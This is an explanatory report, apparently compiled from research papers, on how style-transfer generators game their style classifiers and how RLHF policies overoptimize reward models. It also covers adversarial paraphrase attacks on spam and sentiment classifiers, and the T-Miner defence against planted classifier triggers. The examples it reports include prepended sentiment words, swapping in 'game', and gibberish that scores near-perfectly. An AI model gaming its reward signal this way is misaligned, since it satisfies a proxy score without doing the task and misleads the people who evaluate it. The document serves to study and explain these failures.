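# Classifier gaming in text style transfer and reward hacking in language model training

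## The two tasks and the training setup they share

Text style transfer is the task of rewriting a text to change one attribute, such as formality or sentiment, while keeping the rest of its meaning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models to write responses people prefer. Neural-network research on style transfer began in 2017, and by 2022 RLHF had become a way to make large language models follow instructions.

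Both methods train one model to write text and use a second model to score what it writes. In style transfer, the second model is a style classifier, trained on labelled text to estimate the probability that a sentence has the target style. In RLHF, it is a reward model, trained on human preferences to give each response a numerical score. This report calls both of them scoring models. A scoring model only approximates human judgment, and in both fields the writing model has sometimes learned to raise the score without doing what its designers wanted. Language model researchers call this reward hacking.

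### Rewriting a sentence in another style

*Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020), a survey of more than 100 papers, gives the example of rewriting the informal "Come and sit!" as the formal "Please consider taking a seat." A system for this task takes a source sentence and a target style, and must keep the content of the first while matching the second. A system that answered every input with the same formal sentence would get the style right but lose the content.

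Researchers use the word "style" loosely. The most popular version of the task turns negative reviews into positive ones, which changes what the reviewer claims. Jin and colleagues explain that most neural work relies on a data-driven definition, in which style is whatever differs between two collections of text and content is whatever they share. In the widely used Yelp dataset, one collection contains reviews with low ratings and the other contains reviews with high ratings. Under this definition, any regular difference between the two collections is part of the style, even if nobody intended it to be.

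A style transfer system can be trained like a machine translation system, on pairs of sentences that have the same content in two styles. Such pairs, called parallel data, are scarce because, as *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) points out, writers hardly ever produce them. Someone who posts an angry restaurant review doesn't also write a delighted version. Toshevska and Gievska (2021), in *A Review of Text Style Transfer using Deep Learning*, list 21,075 pairs from Shakespeare's plays, which exist because someone had paraphrased the plays line by line in modern English. For formality, crowd workers rewrote informal sentences from Yahoo Answers, which gave about 113,000 pairs. Yelp, by comparison, has 8.6 million unpaired reviews, whose star ratings serve as labels. The overview *Text Style Transfer* (2024) still ranks the shortage of parallel data as the field's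 biggest challenge.

Without pairs, a model has no correct answer to imitate, so the training signal must come from another source. *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment* (Shen, Lei and colleagues, 2017) trained one network to turn a sentence into a vector that holds its content but not its style, and another to turn the vector into a sentence in the other style. It also trained them to make the rewritten sentences, as a group, resemble real sentences of that style. Human judges found that the system changed the sentiment and kept the content in 41.5% of cases. The model from *Toward Controlled Generation of Text* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2017), which learned from a classifier, did so in 41.0%.

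### How researchers measure success

A good rewrite has the new style, keeps the old content and reads naturally. Researchers usually measure each property separately. *Style Transfer in Text* (2017) proposed early measures of style and content preservation, and researchers soon added a measure of fluency.

Transfer accuracy is the share of outputs that a style classifier assigns to the target style. Write $c(y)$ for the classifier's probability that sentence $y$ has that style. Sancheti, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Rewards Framework for Text Style Transfer*, count an output as a success when this probability exceeds 0.5, so for $N$ outputs

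$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[c(y_i)>0.5\right].$$

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, is the usual choice for measuring content preservation. For each length from one to four words, it computes the fraction of word sequences in the output that also occur in a comparison text. It then takes the geometric mean of the four fractions and lowers the result if the output is too short. The comparison text is a human rewrite where one exists and the source sentence otherwise. BLEU fits this task badly. "Come and sit!" and "Please consider taking a seat." have a BLEU score of zero because they share no words, even though the second sentence is the kind of rewrite the task asks for. Copying the source scores about 40 points out of 100 against the human rewrites of Yelp reviews, according to Jin and colleagues.

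Embedding similarity is more tolerant of new wording. A model turns each text into a vector $e(\cdot)$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\mathrm{sim}(x,y)=\frac{e(x)\cdot e(y)}{\|e(x)\|\,\|e(y)\|}.$$

Fluency is usually measured by perplexity, which comes from a separate language model $p_{\text{LM}}$. For an output of $T$ words,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_{\text{LM}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})\right).$$

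Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing uniformly among 20 words at every position. Common words tend to score better than rare ones, so "good" tends to score better than "agreeable" where both mean the same.

No single measure is enough. Sancheti and colleagues note that copying the source preserves content best but leaves the style unchanged. Researchers have doubted for years whether the measures work even in combination. In *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation*, Pang (2019) called the then-current approach flawed because the tasks did not represent real uses of style transfer.

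More recent evidence gives the doubters considerable support. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025) compared the automatic measures and GPT-4's ratings with human ratings of text from GPT-3.5, two open 7-billion-parameter models and several smaller fine-tuned ones. The table gives the Pearson correlations with human ratings for English, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Detoxification means rewriting toxic text as clean text.

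| Property | Automatic measure | Sentiment | Detoxification | GPT-4 rating, sentiment | GPT-4 rating, detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Classifier accuracy | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Content | BLEU with the source | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Content | Embedding similarity | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Fluency | GPT-2 perplexity | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

Combining the best of the older measures into one score did not help. The combined score's correlation with overall human ratings was 0.32 for sentiment and −0.04 for detoxification. These correlations were calculated on existing outputs. Training against a measure is a harder test of it, because the writing model then moves towards whatever the measure happens to reward.

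### Turning a classifier into a training signal

Although the style classifier is a neural network, its gradients can't be used directly to train the generator (the model that writes the rewrites) to raise $c(y)$, because the generator outputs discrete words. At each position, the generator computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and a sampling step then selects one. A small change in the generator's parameters shifts the probabilities smoothly, but the selected word either stays the same or switches to a different one, so no useful gradient passes through the sampling step.

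One way round the problem is REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a generator with parameters $\theta$ writes $y$ when the input is $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be the score of that output. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

We derive the gradient of the expected score by writing the expectation as a sum over all possible sentences and using the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. In practice, the training program samples a sentence, scores it, and changes the parameters to make that sentence more probable in proportion to its score. The score doesn't have to be differentiable, so any function that returns a number will work, including BLEU.

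Shen and colleagues avoided REINFORCE because its gradient estimates vary so much from sample to sample that training can become unstable. A common fix is to subtract a baseline from the reward. For Sancheti and colleagues' content reward, the baseline is the score of the sentence the generator produces by taking the most probable word at every step, so training raises the probability of a sampled sentence only if it scores higher. Another weakness is that a whole sentence receives a single score. *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* (2019) deals with this by completing each partial sentence several times, averaging the scores, and crediting each word with the change it makes to the average.

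The alternative is to skip the sampling step during training. Hu and colleagues gave the classifier the generator's whole probability distribution in place of a chosen word. In the form that Liu, Neubig and Wieting (2020) use in *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards*, the input to the classifier at position $t$ is

$$\hat{w}_t=p_t W=\sum_{v}p_t(v)\,w_v,$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the generator's probability for word $v$, $w_v$ is the vector that represents $v$ inside the classifier, and $W$ is the matrix of all these vectors. If the generator puts 0.6 on "good" and 0.4 on "bad", the classifier gets a blend of the two. Every operation is now smooth, so gradients run from the classifier back into the generator, and each position gets its own signal.

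The blend doesn't correspond to any actual word, so what the classifier judges in training differs from the real words a finished system has to output. *Content preserving text generation with attribute controls* (2018) identifies this mismatch, adds that the approximation gets worse with large vocabularies, and samples real words instead. Hu and colleagues reduced the gap by sharpening the distribution during training until nearly all the probability was on one word. Liu and colleagues use soft embeddings for the classifier and REINFORCE for content similarity and fluency in the same system.

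### Learning a reward from human comparisons

For most qualities people want from a language model, such as helpfulness, there is no existing labelled dataset to train a classifier on. RLHF instead trains its scoring model on judgments collected from people.

The process usually starts with a language model that has already had some supervised training on responses written by people, as in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). One copy of this model stays fixed as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, while another, the policy $\pi_\theta$, is trained further. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for what style transfer researchers call a generator.) Three steps follow.

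1. People compare responses. The model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the best. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, offered four at a time, partly to spread the cost of reading the prompt, and asked for choices because people struggled to give consistent absolute grades. Even choices are noisy: on two of the tasks the researchers themselves agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%.

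2. The comparisons train a reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$ with parameters $\phi$. For pairs in which a person preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss to minimize is

$$L(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\right)\right],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

3. The policy trains against the reward model by reinforcement learning, usually with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a relative of REINFORCE that limits how far each update can move the policy.

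The loss in the second step uses the gap between two rewards to predict which response a person will prefer. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance for each response, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance for the higher-scoring one. With four options, Ziegler and colleagues replace $\sigma$ with the chosen response's share of the exponentiated rewards, $e^{r(x,y_b)}/\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}$, where $y_b$ is the response the person picked. Both versions depend only on the gaps between rewards, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself.

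The third step includes a restraint. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) describes the same arrangement that Ziegler and colleagues used five years earlier, in which a coefficient $\beta$ controls how far the policy may move from the reference policy. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

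Each text that the policy writes has a probability under the policy and a probability under the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. If the policy makes a response eight times as probable as the reference policy does, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 2.1, and the response's reward falls by about $2.1\beta$, a deduction called the KL penalty.

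### One objective for both

Both methods maximize a learned score minus a cost for straying:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\,d(x,y)\right].$$

| Symbol | Text style transfer | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | source sentence | prompt |
| $y$ | rewritten sentence | response |
| $\pi_\theta$ | generator | policy |
| $r(x,y)$ | $\log c(y)$, from the style classifier | $r_\phi(x,y)$, from the reward model |
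| $d(x,y)$ | $1-\mathrm{sim}(x,y)$, distance from the source text | $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, drift from the reference policy |
| $\beta$ | weight of the content anchor | weight of the KL penalty |

A content anchor is any training term that rewards the output for staying close in content to the source text, and $1-\mathrm{sim}(x,y)$ is its simplest form. Real systems tend to use more terms. Liu and colleagues, for example, add terms for fluency, for reconstructing the source, and for the score from an adversarial discriminator, a model trained alongside the generator to distinguish the generator's outputs from human-written sentences.

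The two versions of $d$ have the same place in the formula but measure different things. The content anchor compares the source text with the rewrite, while the KL penalty compares only the probabilities that two models assign to the same response. An RLHF prompt is usually a request, so there is no source content for the response to keep.

One experiment by Ziegler and colleagues nearly combines the two tasks. Before collecting human comparisons for sentiment, they trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and used its log odds that a text is positive as the reward, with a KL penalty to restrain the policy. The score came from a style classifier, as in style transfer, but the policy had to continue passages from books in a positive tone rather than rewrite a sentence.

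### Milestones, 2017 to 2022

- March 2017: Hu and colleagues pass gradients from attribute classifiers to a text generator through soft embeddings.
- May 2017: Shen and colleagues train style transfer on non-parallel text.
- 2017: Christiano and colleagues fit a reward model to human comparisons and train agents against it in simulated environments. In the same year Jaques and colleagues use a KL constraint in reinforcement learning with music-theory rewards. Ziegler and colleagues cite both.
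- November 2017: *Style Transfer in Text* proposes measures of transfer strength and content preservation.
- March 2019: *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* trains a generator with REINFORCE on a weighted sum of style, content and fluency scores.
- September 2019: Ziegler and colleagues fine-tune GPT-2 against a reward model with a KL penalty.
- October 2019: Pang criticizes the automatic evaluation of style transfer.
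- May 2020: Sancheti and colleagues use the evaluation measures of style transfer directly as rewards.
- October 2020: Liu and colleagues train style transfer on direct rewards and report that generators can exploit them.
- March 2022: *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* applies the full RLHF pipeline to GPT-3.

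## How a style-transfer generator fools its classifier

Liu and colleagues give the fullest account of a generator gaming its style classifier, which they observed in their own system. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter language model GPT-2 on a weighted sum of rewards for style, content, fluency and naturalness. When they left out some of these rewards, or kept the style classifier fixed throughout training, the generator got excellent scores for sentences that were obviously not proper rewrites to a human reader. It did this differently on Yelp reviews and Amazon product reviews, which are probably the two datasets that sentiment transfer researchers use most.

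### One strong word at the front

On Yelp, Liu and colleagues trained a version of the system without the fluency reward and without the adversarial discriminator. That left the style classifier, the similarity to the source and a small term for reconstructing the source. The generator ended up putting a single word with strong sentiment at the start of the sentence and changing little or nothing after it. For example, "this was my first stop in looking for a wedding dress" became "great this was my first stop in looking for a wedding dress". (The example comes from a sister model with BLEU as its content reward, which produced the same kind of output.)

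To measure how much of the score depended on the added word, the researchers deleted the first word of every output and reran the classifier. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 58.4%. Deleting the first word can also damage a genuine rewrite, but the repaired model lost only six points in the same test, so about a third of the gaming model's outputs probably got their label only because of the added word.

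Accuracy was still 58.4% after the deletion, compared with only 4.1% for unchanged source sentences. If every output had been a copy with a word in front, accuracy should have dropped almost to 4.1%. The generator must therefore have changed something later in many of the sentences, but the deletion test doesn't measure whether those changes were any good.

The usual automatic measures gave no warning:

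| Yelp | Classifier accuracy (%) | Perplexity | BLEU with human rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source copied unchanged | 4.1 | 204 | 22.5 |
| Human rewrites | 70.7 | 236 | – |
| Same system before reward training | 91.7 | 392 | 18.7 |
| Gaming model | 95.2 | 353 | 20.7 |

The gaming model had higher accuracy and higher BLEU than all five published systems in the comparison, and lower perplexity than three of them. The trick scores well on BLEU because adding a word to the front of the source sentence keeps all of its word sequences intact. On Yelp, the unchanged source already has a better BLEU score than any of the systems. Perplexity averages over the whole sentence, so one misplaced word has a limited effect. Liu and colleagues concluded that the fluency reward alone would not have stopped the trick.

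### "Game" and "phone"

On the Amazon data, the fault appeared when the style classifier stayed fixed during reward training, apparently with all the other rewards in place. The generator learned to replace nouns with "game" or "phone". It changed "I made beef bolognese in the oven" to "i made beef bolognese in the game" and left the rest of the sentence, which said the dish turned out wonderfully, as it was. In a complaint about jeans, it changed the jeans to phones.

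In the training data, "game" occurs 58 times in positive reviews and 7,548 times in negative ones, although the two collections are about the same size. A classifier trained on these labels can therefore be expected to treat the word as a sign of a negative review. The researchers who prepared the dataset for style transfer pointed out the imbalance in 2018, and Liu and colleagues later found that a strong generator will exploit it. In 500 outputs written from positive reviews, their generator used "game" 291 times. The word didn't appear in the 500 source sentences, and it appeared only once in the human rewrites of them.

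This earned an accuracy of 83.2%. Human rewrites of the same reviews, which were meant as correct answers, reached 43.0%, so the classifier rejected more than half of them. A machine score so far above the human one is only a noisy sign that a generator is fooling its classifier. On Yelp, all five published systems also beat the human rewrites, which scored 70.7%, but on a formality dataset the human rewrites scored highest, at 84.5%.

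Two published systems had already shown milder forms of the problem. Given the same 500 reviews, Tag-and-Generate, a 2020 system that removes the words carrying the source style and fills the gaps, produced "game" 69 times, and B-GST produced it 55 times. Liu and colleagues warn that several other methods may run the same risk, since they also rely on a fixed classifier or on words that are much more frequent in one style.

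### A second classifier and a panel of raters

The accuracy figures suggest that the generator was not just exploiting a weakness in one network, because a convolutional network supplied the reward and fastText, a much simpler model, measured accuracy. As a further check on the Amazon outputs, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a third classifier from BERT, a pre-trained language model.

| Amazon outputs | fastText accuracy (%) | BERT accuracy (%) |
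|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 43.0 | 51.3 |
| Repaired model | 62.2 | 57.6 |
| Gaming model | 83.2 | 70.4 |

BERT ranked the three models in the same order but was harder to fool. The gaming model's lead over the repaired model shrank from 21 points to about 13. The stronger architecture seems to have helped somewhat, but all the classifiers were presumably trained on the same lopsided reviews, so changing the architecture could not remove the association between "game" and a low rating.

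Human ratings differed more sharply from the classifier's results. Three people rated each of 100 sampled outputs per system, scoring style and content from 1 to 3 and fluency from 0 to 1. On Amazon, Tag-and-Generate had an automatic accuracy of 79.9% and the repaired model 62.2%, but the raters scored the repaired model higher on style (2.09 to 1.98) and content (2.10 to 1.95). The two systems tied on fluency.

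This result is only suggestive, because the difference in style is about a tenth of a point and the reported statistical significance applies to the mean of all three ratings, not to style alone. The raters also never saw the gaming model's outputs. Still, they noticed no benefit from Tag-and-Generate's 18 extra points of classifier accuracy, which is consistent with the modest correlations that Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025.

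### Editing a latent code until the label flips

In the Yelp and Amazon experiments the generator picked up its tricks over many training updates. Gradient-guided editing gets into similar trouble without training the generator against the classifier at all. Wang, Hua and Wan (2019), in *Controllable Unsupervised Text Attribute Transfer via Editing Entangled Latent Representation*, set out the method that later work built on. It has two parts, which they train separately. An autoencoder has an encoder that turns a sentence into a vector $z$, the latent code, and a decoder that turns the code back into the sentence. A classifier $C$ reads the style from the code. To rewrite a sentence, the program looks for the nearest code that the classifier assigns to the target style $s'$:

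$$z'=\arg\min_{z^*}\|z^*-z\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(z^*)=s'.$$

It approximates the answer by following the classifier's gradient. In ordinary training the input stays fixed and the gradient changes the classifier's parameters. Here the parameters stay fixed and the gradient changes the input:

$$z\leftarrow z-w\,\nabla_z L\left(C(z),s'\right),$$

where $L$ is the classification loss for the target style and $w$ is the step size. The program tries step sizes from small to large, shrinks each one as it goes, and stops when the classifier's output is close enough to the target. The decoder then writes out the edited code.

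Their examples show the effect of the step size $w$. With $w=1$, "really good service and food" came back unchanged, so the code can evidently move some distance without changing the sentence. With $w=3$ it became "very good food but service is terrible!", and with $w=6$ it became "very terrible service and food!".

Wang and colleagues took the idea from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. In the standard illustration, retold in *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020), a classifier labels a picture of a panda a gibbon after the addition of noise too faint to see. Wang and colleagues had a different aim. They wrote that they wanted a real change of attribute, "not a tiny adversarial perturbation to fool the classifier". But their optimization problem calls for the smallest change that satisfies the classifier,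 which is more or less how adversarial examples are made.

They also admitted that the system sometimes picked up biases in the data that were unrelated to the attribute, and sometimes added phrases that matched the target style but served no purpose. Liu and colleagues measured the first problem on Amazon and the second on Yelp, more than a year after this paper appeared.

Fan, Li and Wei (2022), in *Gradient-guided Unsupervised Text Style Transfer via Contrastive Learning*, argued that edits of this kind often turn into attacks on the classifier, and tried to count how often. They sort edits by whether the predicted label changes and whether the decoded sentence changes:

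| | Sentence unchanged | Sentence changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Label unchanged** | *Keep* | – |
| **Label changed** | *Attack* | – |

An edit in the *Attack* cell has moved the code far enough to flip the classifier, yet the decoder still writes the original sentence. Nothing has happened to the text, so the new label must be a mistake about it. Their measure of robustness is

$$\text{Suc}=\frac{\text{Keep}}{\text{Keep}+\text{Attack}}.$$

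If 100 edits leave the sentence as it was and the label flips in 20 of them, Suc is 0.8. Very small steps push the value towards 1 for any classifier, because hardly any labels flip, so Fan and colleagues compare classifiers at equal amounts of change. (They describe this amount as the proportion of changed sentences, though the sum they give for it counts changed labels.)

Suc is a clean measure, but it covers only half of the table because it counts only codes that fool the classifier without changing the text. An edit that changes even one word is excluded, so Suc would not count putting "great" in front of an otherwise unchanged sentence as an attack, nor would it count the output about bolognese cooked in a game. It is therefore a lower bound on the problem.

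Their remedy is a classifier that takes two sentences and estimates how likely they are to share a style, whereas an ordinary classifier maps a single code directly to a probability for each style. For each rewrite, the program samples ten sentences in the target style and ten in other styles, then adjusts the code to make it more similar to the first ten and less similar to the rest. They hope these comparisons leave fewer ways to satisfy the classifier without changing the style.

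At equal amounts of change, the comparison-based classifier had the higher Suc. Its effect on the finished rewrites is harder to isolate because Fan and colleagues also retrained the autoencoder to place sentences with similar content close together. In their tests on Yelp, the older method reached 88.2% accuracy. The new classifier alone raised this to 89.3%, the new autoencoder alone to 90.9%, and both together to 91.0%. The classifier therefore added almost no accuracy when combined with the new autoencoder, although with both in place the outputs kept noticeably more of the source's wording.

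Human raters preferred the combined system to the older one, scoring them 3.85 and 3.37 out of 5 for style on Yelp. But the combined system still turned a review that called the staff helpful, kind and reasonably priced into "they were so gross, disgusting, but even beans."

### Attacks that use the same objective on purpose

Researchers who deliberately attack text classifiers, usually to expose weaknesses so that someone can fix them, have arrived at almost the same training set-up as style transfer. Xu and colleagues list four conditions for a good adversarial example in text. It must fool the classifier, stay similar to the original, read naturally, and keep its true label. All but the last match the usual measures of style transfer.

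An early case is Wong (2017), in *DANCin SEQ2SEQ*, which trained a generator with REINFORCE to rewrite spam so that a fixed spam filter would let it through. The reward was

$$r(x,y)=\lambda_1\,q(y)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{sim}(x,y),$$

where $q(y)$ is the filter's probability that the message is legitimate and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the embedding similarity of the original and the rewrite. Replace "legitimate" with "positive" and this is a style-transfer objective with a content anchor. The experiment was preliminary. Training collapsed within a few passes over the data, and most of the rewrites that kept their meaning raised the filter's score without crossing the threshold.

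In 2017, Wong also described a failure and called it "reward-hacking". As training went on, the generator learned to get a large reward by abandoning the message and stringing together words typical of legitimate office email. The filter classified this text as legitimate with enough confidence to outweigh the penalty for lost meaning. The generator's task was to fool the filter with a message that kept its original meaning, so this was reward hacking because the generator had learned an easier way to fool the filter without preserving the meaning.

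The more recent attack papers borrow from RLHF. Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, train a paraphrasing model with PPO. Their reward gives equal weight to confusing the classifier and keeping the meaning, and a KL penalty limits drift. They then add the paraphrases to the classifier's training data. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, reward a paraphraser for lowering the classifier's confidence in the right label. They also use a KL penalty, for which they cite Ziegler and colleagues. A paraphrase gets no reward if it fails any of several checks on meaning, grammar and length.

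Roth and colleagues had to revise their reward repeatedly. For example, the model softened sentences by starting or ending them with words such as "however" or "nonetheless", much like the "great" on Yelp, so they wrote a rule against it. They then asked people whether the successful attacks on a classifier of financial news had kept the sentiment of the original. Only 59% had, compared with 50% for the strongest rival attack and 100% for the paraphraser before training, which rarely fooled the classifier. The check was small, and the figure depends heavily on how strict the raters are. Even so, the sentiment had changed in about four out of ten cases, so the classifier's change of label was at least partly justified in those.

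Attacks on sentiment classifiers can show the reverse of style-transfer gaming. Xu and colleagues asked people to judge the outputs of three attack methods and found that each gave up some of the original sentiment to gain attacking power. They say that the methods "cheat" by flipping the sentiment of the sentence, whereas a style-transfer generator cheats by leaving it unchanged. Each system drifts towards what the other was supposed to do, presumably because both outcomes earn the reward and the optimizer doesn't favor the intended one.

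Their work also helps interpret the BERT check on Amazon. The attack that changed the fewest words and pushed sentences only just across the classifier's decision boundary was the worst at fooling a separate BERT model. An exploit fitted so closely to one network tends not to work on another. The "game" trick did fool BERT, which is consistent with the view that it exploited the data rather than a quirk of one network.

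*T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) is a defence that relies on this behaviour to find hidden triggers. These are words that an attacker has planted in a classifier's training data so that any sentence containing them gets the label the attacker wants. *T-Miner* trains a style-transfer generator with the suspect classifier as its discriminator and inspects the words the generator adds. If there is a trigger, the generator is likely to find it, because few other changes this small flip the label. The full procedure sorted 1,100 models into clean and infected ones with 98.75% accuracy. It needed an extra filtering step because clean classifiers also have words that flip the label of nearly any sentence.

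### What separates a transfer from an attack

Let $h(y)$ be the style that a human reader would assign to the output $y$.

| | Classifier's label | Reader's label $h(y)$ | Other content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style transfer | target | target | kept |
| Adversarial attack | target | source | kept |

The objective has no term for readers' judgment, $h(y)$, because the classifier was supposed to stand in for it. Raising the classifier's score produces a transfer when the classifier agrees with readers, but when they disagree it can produce an attack, which is text that fools the classifier without convincing readers. Fluency rewards don't rule this out, because a good attack is also fluent.

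The content anchor can even tip the balance the wrong way. The repaired model of Liu and colleagues rewrote the wedding-dress sentence by changing "first stop" to "best stop", which is at least an attempt at a positive review. Its similarity to the source was 0.819. The version with "great" in front had a similarity of 0.952. Their training weights for Yelp were 20 for similarity and 2 for the logarithm of the classifier's probability. Leaving aside the other terms and a small adjustment for length, the two sentences earn equal rewards when

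$$2\ln\frac{c(\text{rewrite})}{c(\text{prefixed copy})}=20\,(0.952-0.819)=2.66,$$

that is, when the classifier gives the rewrite about 3.8 times the probability that it gives the prefixed copy. If the rewrite gets 0.95, the prefixed copy earns more as soon as its own probability passes 0.25. It doesn't have to fool the classifier outright. A real change of sentiment has to alter the sentence, and the anchor charges for every alteration.

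Another term in the objective might distinguish a real change of sentiment from a copy that only fools the classifier, and the attack papers contain one candidate. Roth and colleagues use a separate model, trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and reject a paraphrase if the model gives a probability of contradiction of 0.2 or more. Kassem and Saad reward paraphrases that imply the original and are implied by it. A positive rewrite of a negative review should contradict the original on sentiment, so a style-transfer system could reverse the check and require contradiction. A copy with "great" in front would probably fail. None of the style-transfer systems described above does this, and it wouldn't work for formality, where the rewrite should imply the source. The check also relies on another learned model, and 41% of the attacks in the human validation lost their original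 label even with the check in force. Xu and colleagues consider whether a label has survived to be inherently a question for people, and leave it out of their automatic measures.

The Amazon case is harder still because the classifier isn't clearly wrong. Under the data-driven definition of style, "game" is part of the negative style on Amazon, so replacing "oven" with "game" in the bolognese sentence is a successful transfer. It fails only by the ordinary meaning of "negative", which the training data doesn't define and the objective can't measure.

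## How a language model overoptimizes a reward model

Even when a style-transfer generator fooled its classifier, the requirement to preserve content kept most of the source sentence intact. RLHF has no such requirement, so without some other constraint, a language model can end up producing gibberish.

### Gibberish with a near-perfect score

The clearest case is a 2019 experiment in which Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier of Amazon reviews to train GPT-2 to continue book passages in a positive tone. Each passage had 32 to 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and GPT-2 wrote the next 24.

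The researchers also trained one policy without the KL penalty. They print two of its continuations for each of three excerpts, and all six are the same string: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" In one excerpt, a character wonders whether a man somehow missed an aircraft that exploded.

This policy had lost all variety. An entropy bonus encourages variety by raising the reward of a policy that spreads its probability over many outputs. With the bonus, the six continuations differed from one another, but they were still gibberish, and all six contained "Love this ride instantly". The policies trained with and without the bonus both had a mean score of about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text is positive.

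The classifier had learned to separate good reviews from bad ones. Presumably neither group contained strings like these, so the classifier had not learned to give them low scores. The "game" trick in style transfer exploited a pattern that existed in the Amazon reviews, whereas here the policy had moved to text unlike any review.

The KL penalty kept the text readable, but the product-review classifier was still a poor measure of cheerfulness in fiction. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy on 5,000 human comparisons, and raters preferred its continuations to those of the classifier-trained policy for 77% of the excerpts.

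### Summaries that improved and then got worse

Unrestrained training ends in gibberish. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) studied what happens before that point. They took an early version of their reward model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, and trained policies against it to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Human raters then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters.

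Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimization, human preference fell short of what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference. Researchers call it overoptimization when further gains in the proxy reward (the score the policy is trained on) lower the quality that the score is supposed to measure.

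The furthest policy in the experiment had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the reference policy. A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural. This policy's typical summary is about $e^{250}$, or $10^{108}$, times as probable as it was before reinforcement learning. The policies that Stiennon and colleagues recommend are much closer to the reference policy, at 18 nats for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 14 nats for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Raters preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The same training method can therefore produce a good summarizer or a bad one, depending on how far it moves the policy from the reference policy.

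The penalty coefficient $\beta$ controls the KL divergence only loosely. Against the early reward model, coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 gave policies with divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, so halving the coefficient multiplied the divergence by five.

Ordinary tests of a reward model may give little warning of overoptimization. The final 6.7-billion-parameter reward model chose the correct summary 97.2% of the time when the alternative had the people's roles swapped. It preferred summaries that raters had improved with small edits 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. It did have a bias towards length, and chose the improved version only 62.6% of the time when the edit had made the summary shorter, compared with 76.4% for people. The trained policies also wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their preference rate by about five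 points. (The overoptimization curve comes from the earlier reward model, so these tests don't describe exactly the model that failed.)

ROUGE, a fixed formula that scores summaries by word overlap, much as BLEU scores translations, agreed with raters less often than the learned reward models did. On summaries from the supervised model, ROUGE agreed with raters about 57% of the time. On summaries from the policy trained with human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance, while the reward models agreed with raters 62% of the time.

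Stiennon and colleagues also optimized both kinds of score by best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they optimized ROUGE.

### A reward model in place of human judges

Fitting an equation to a curve like this requires many points, and each point requires many human judgments. To avoid collecting so many judgments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They treated this model's score, the gold reward, as the truth.

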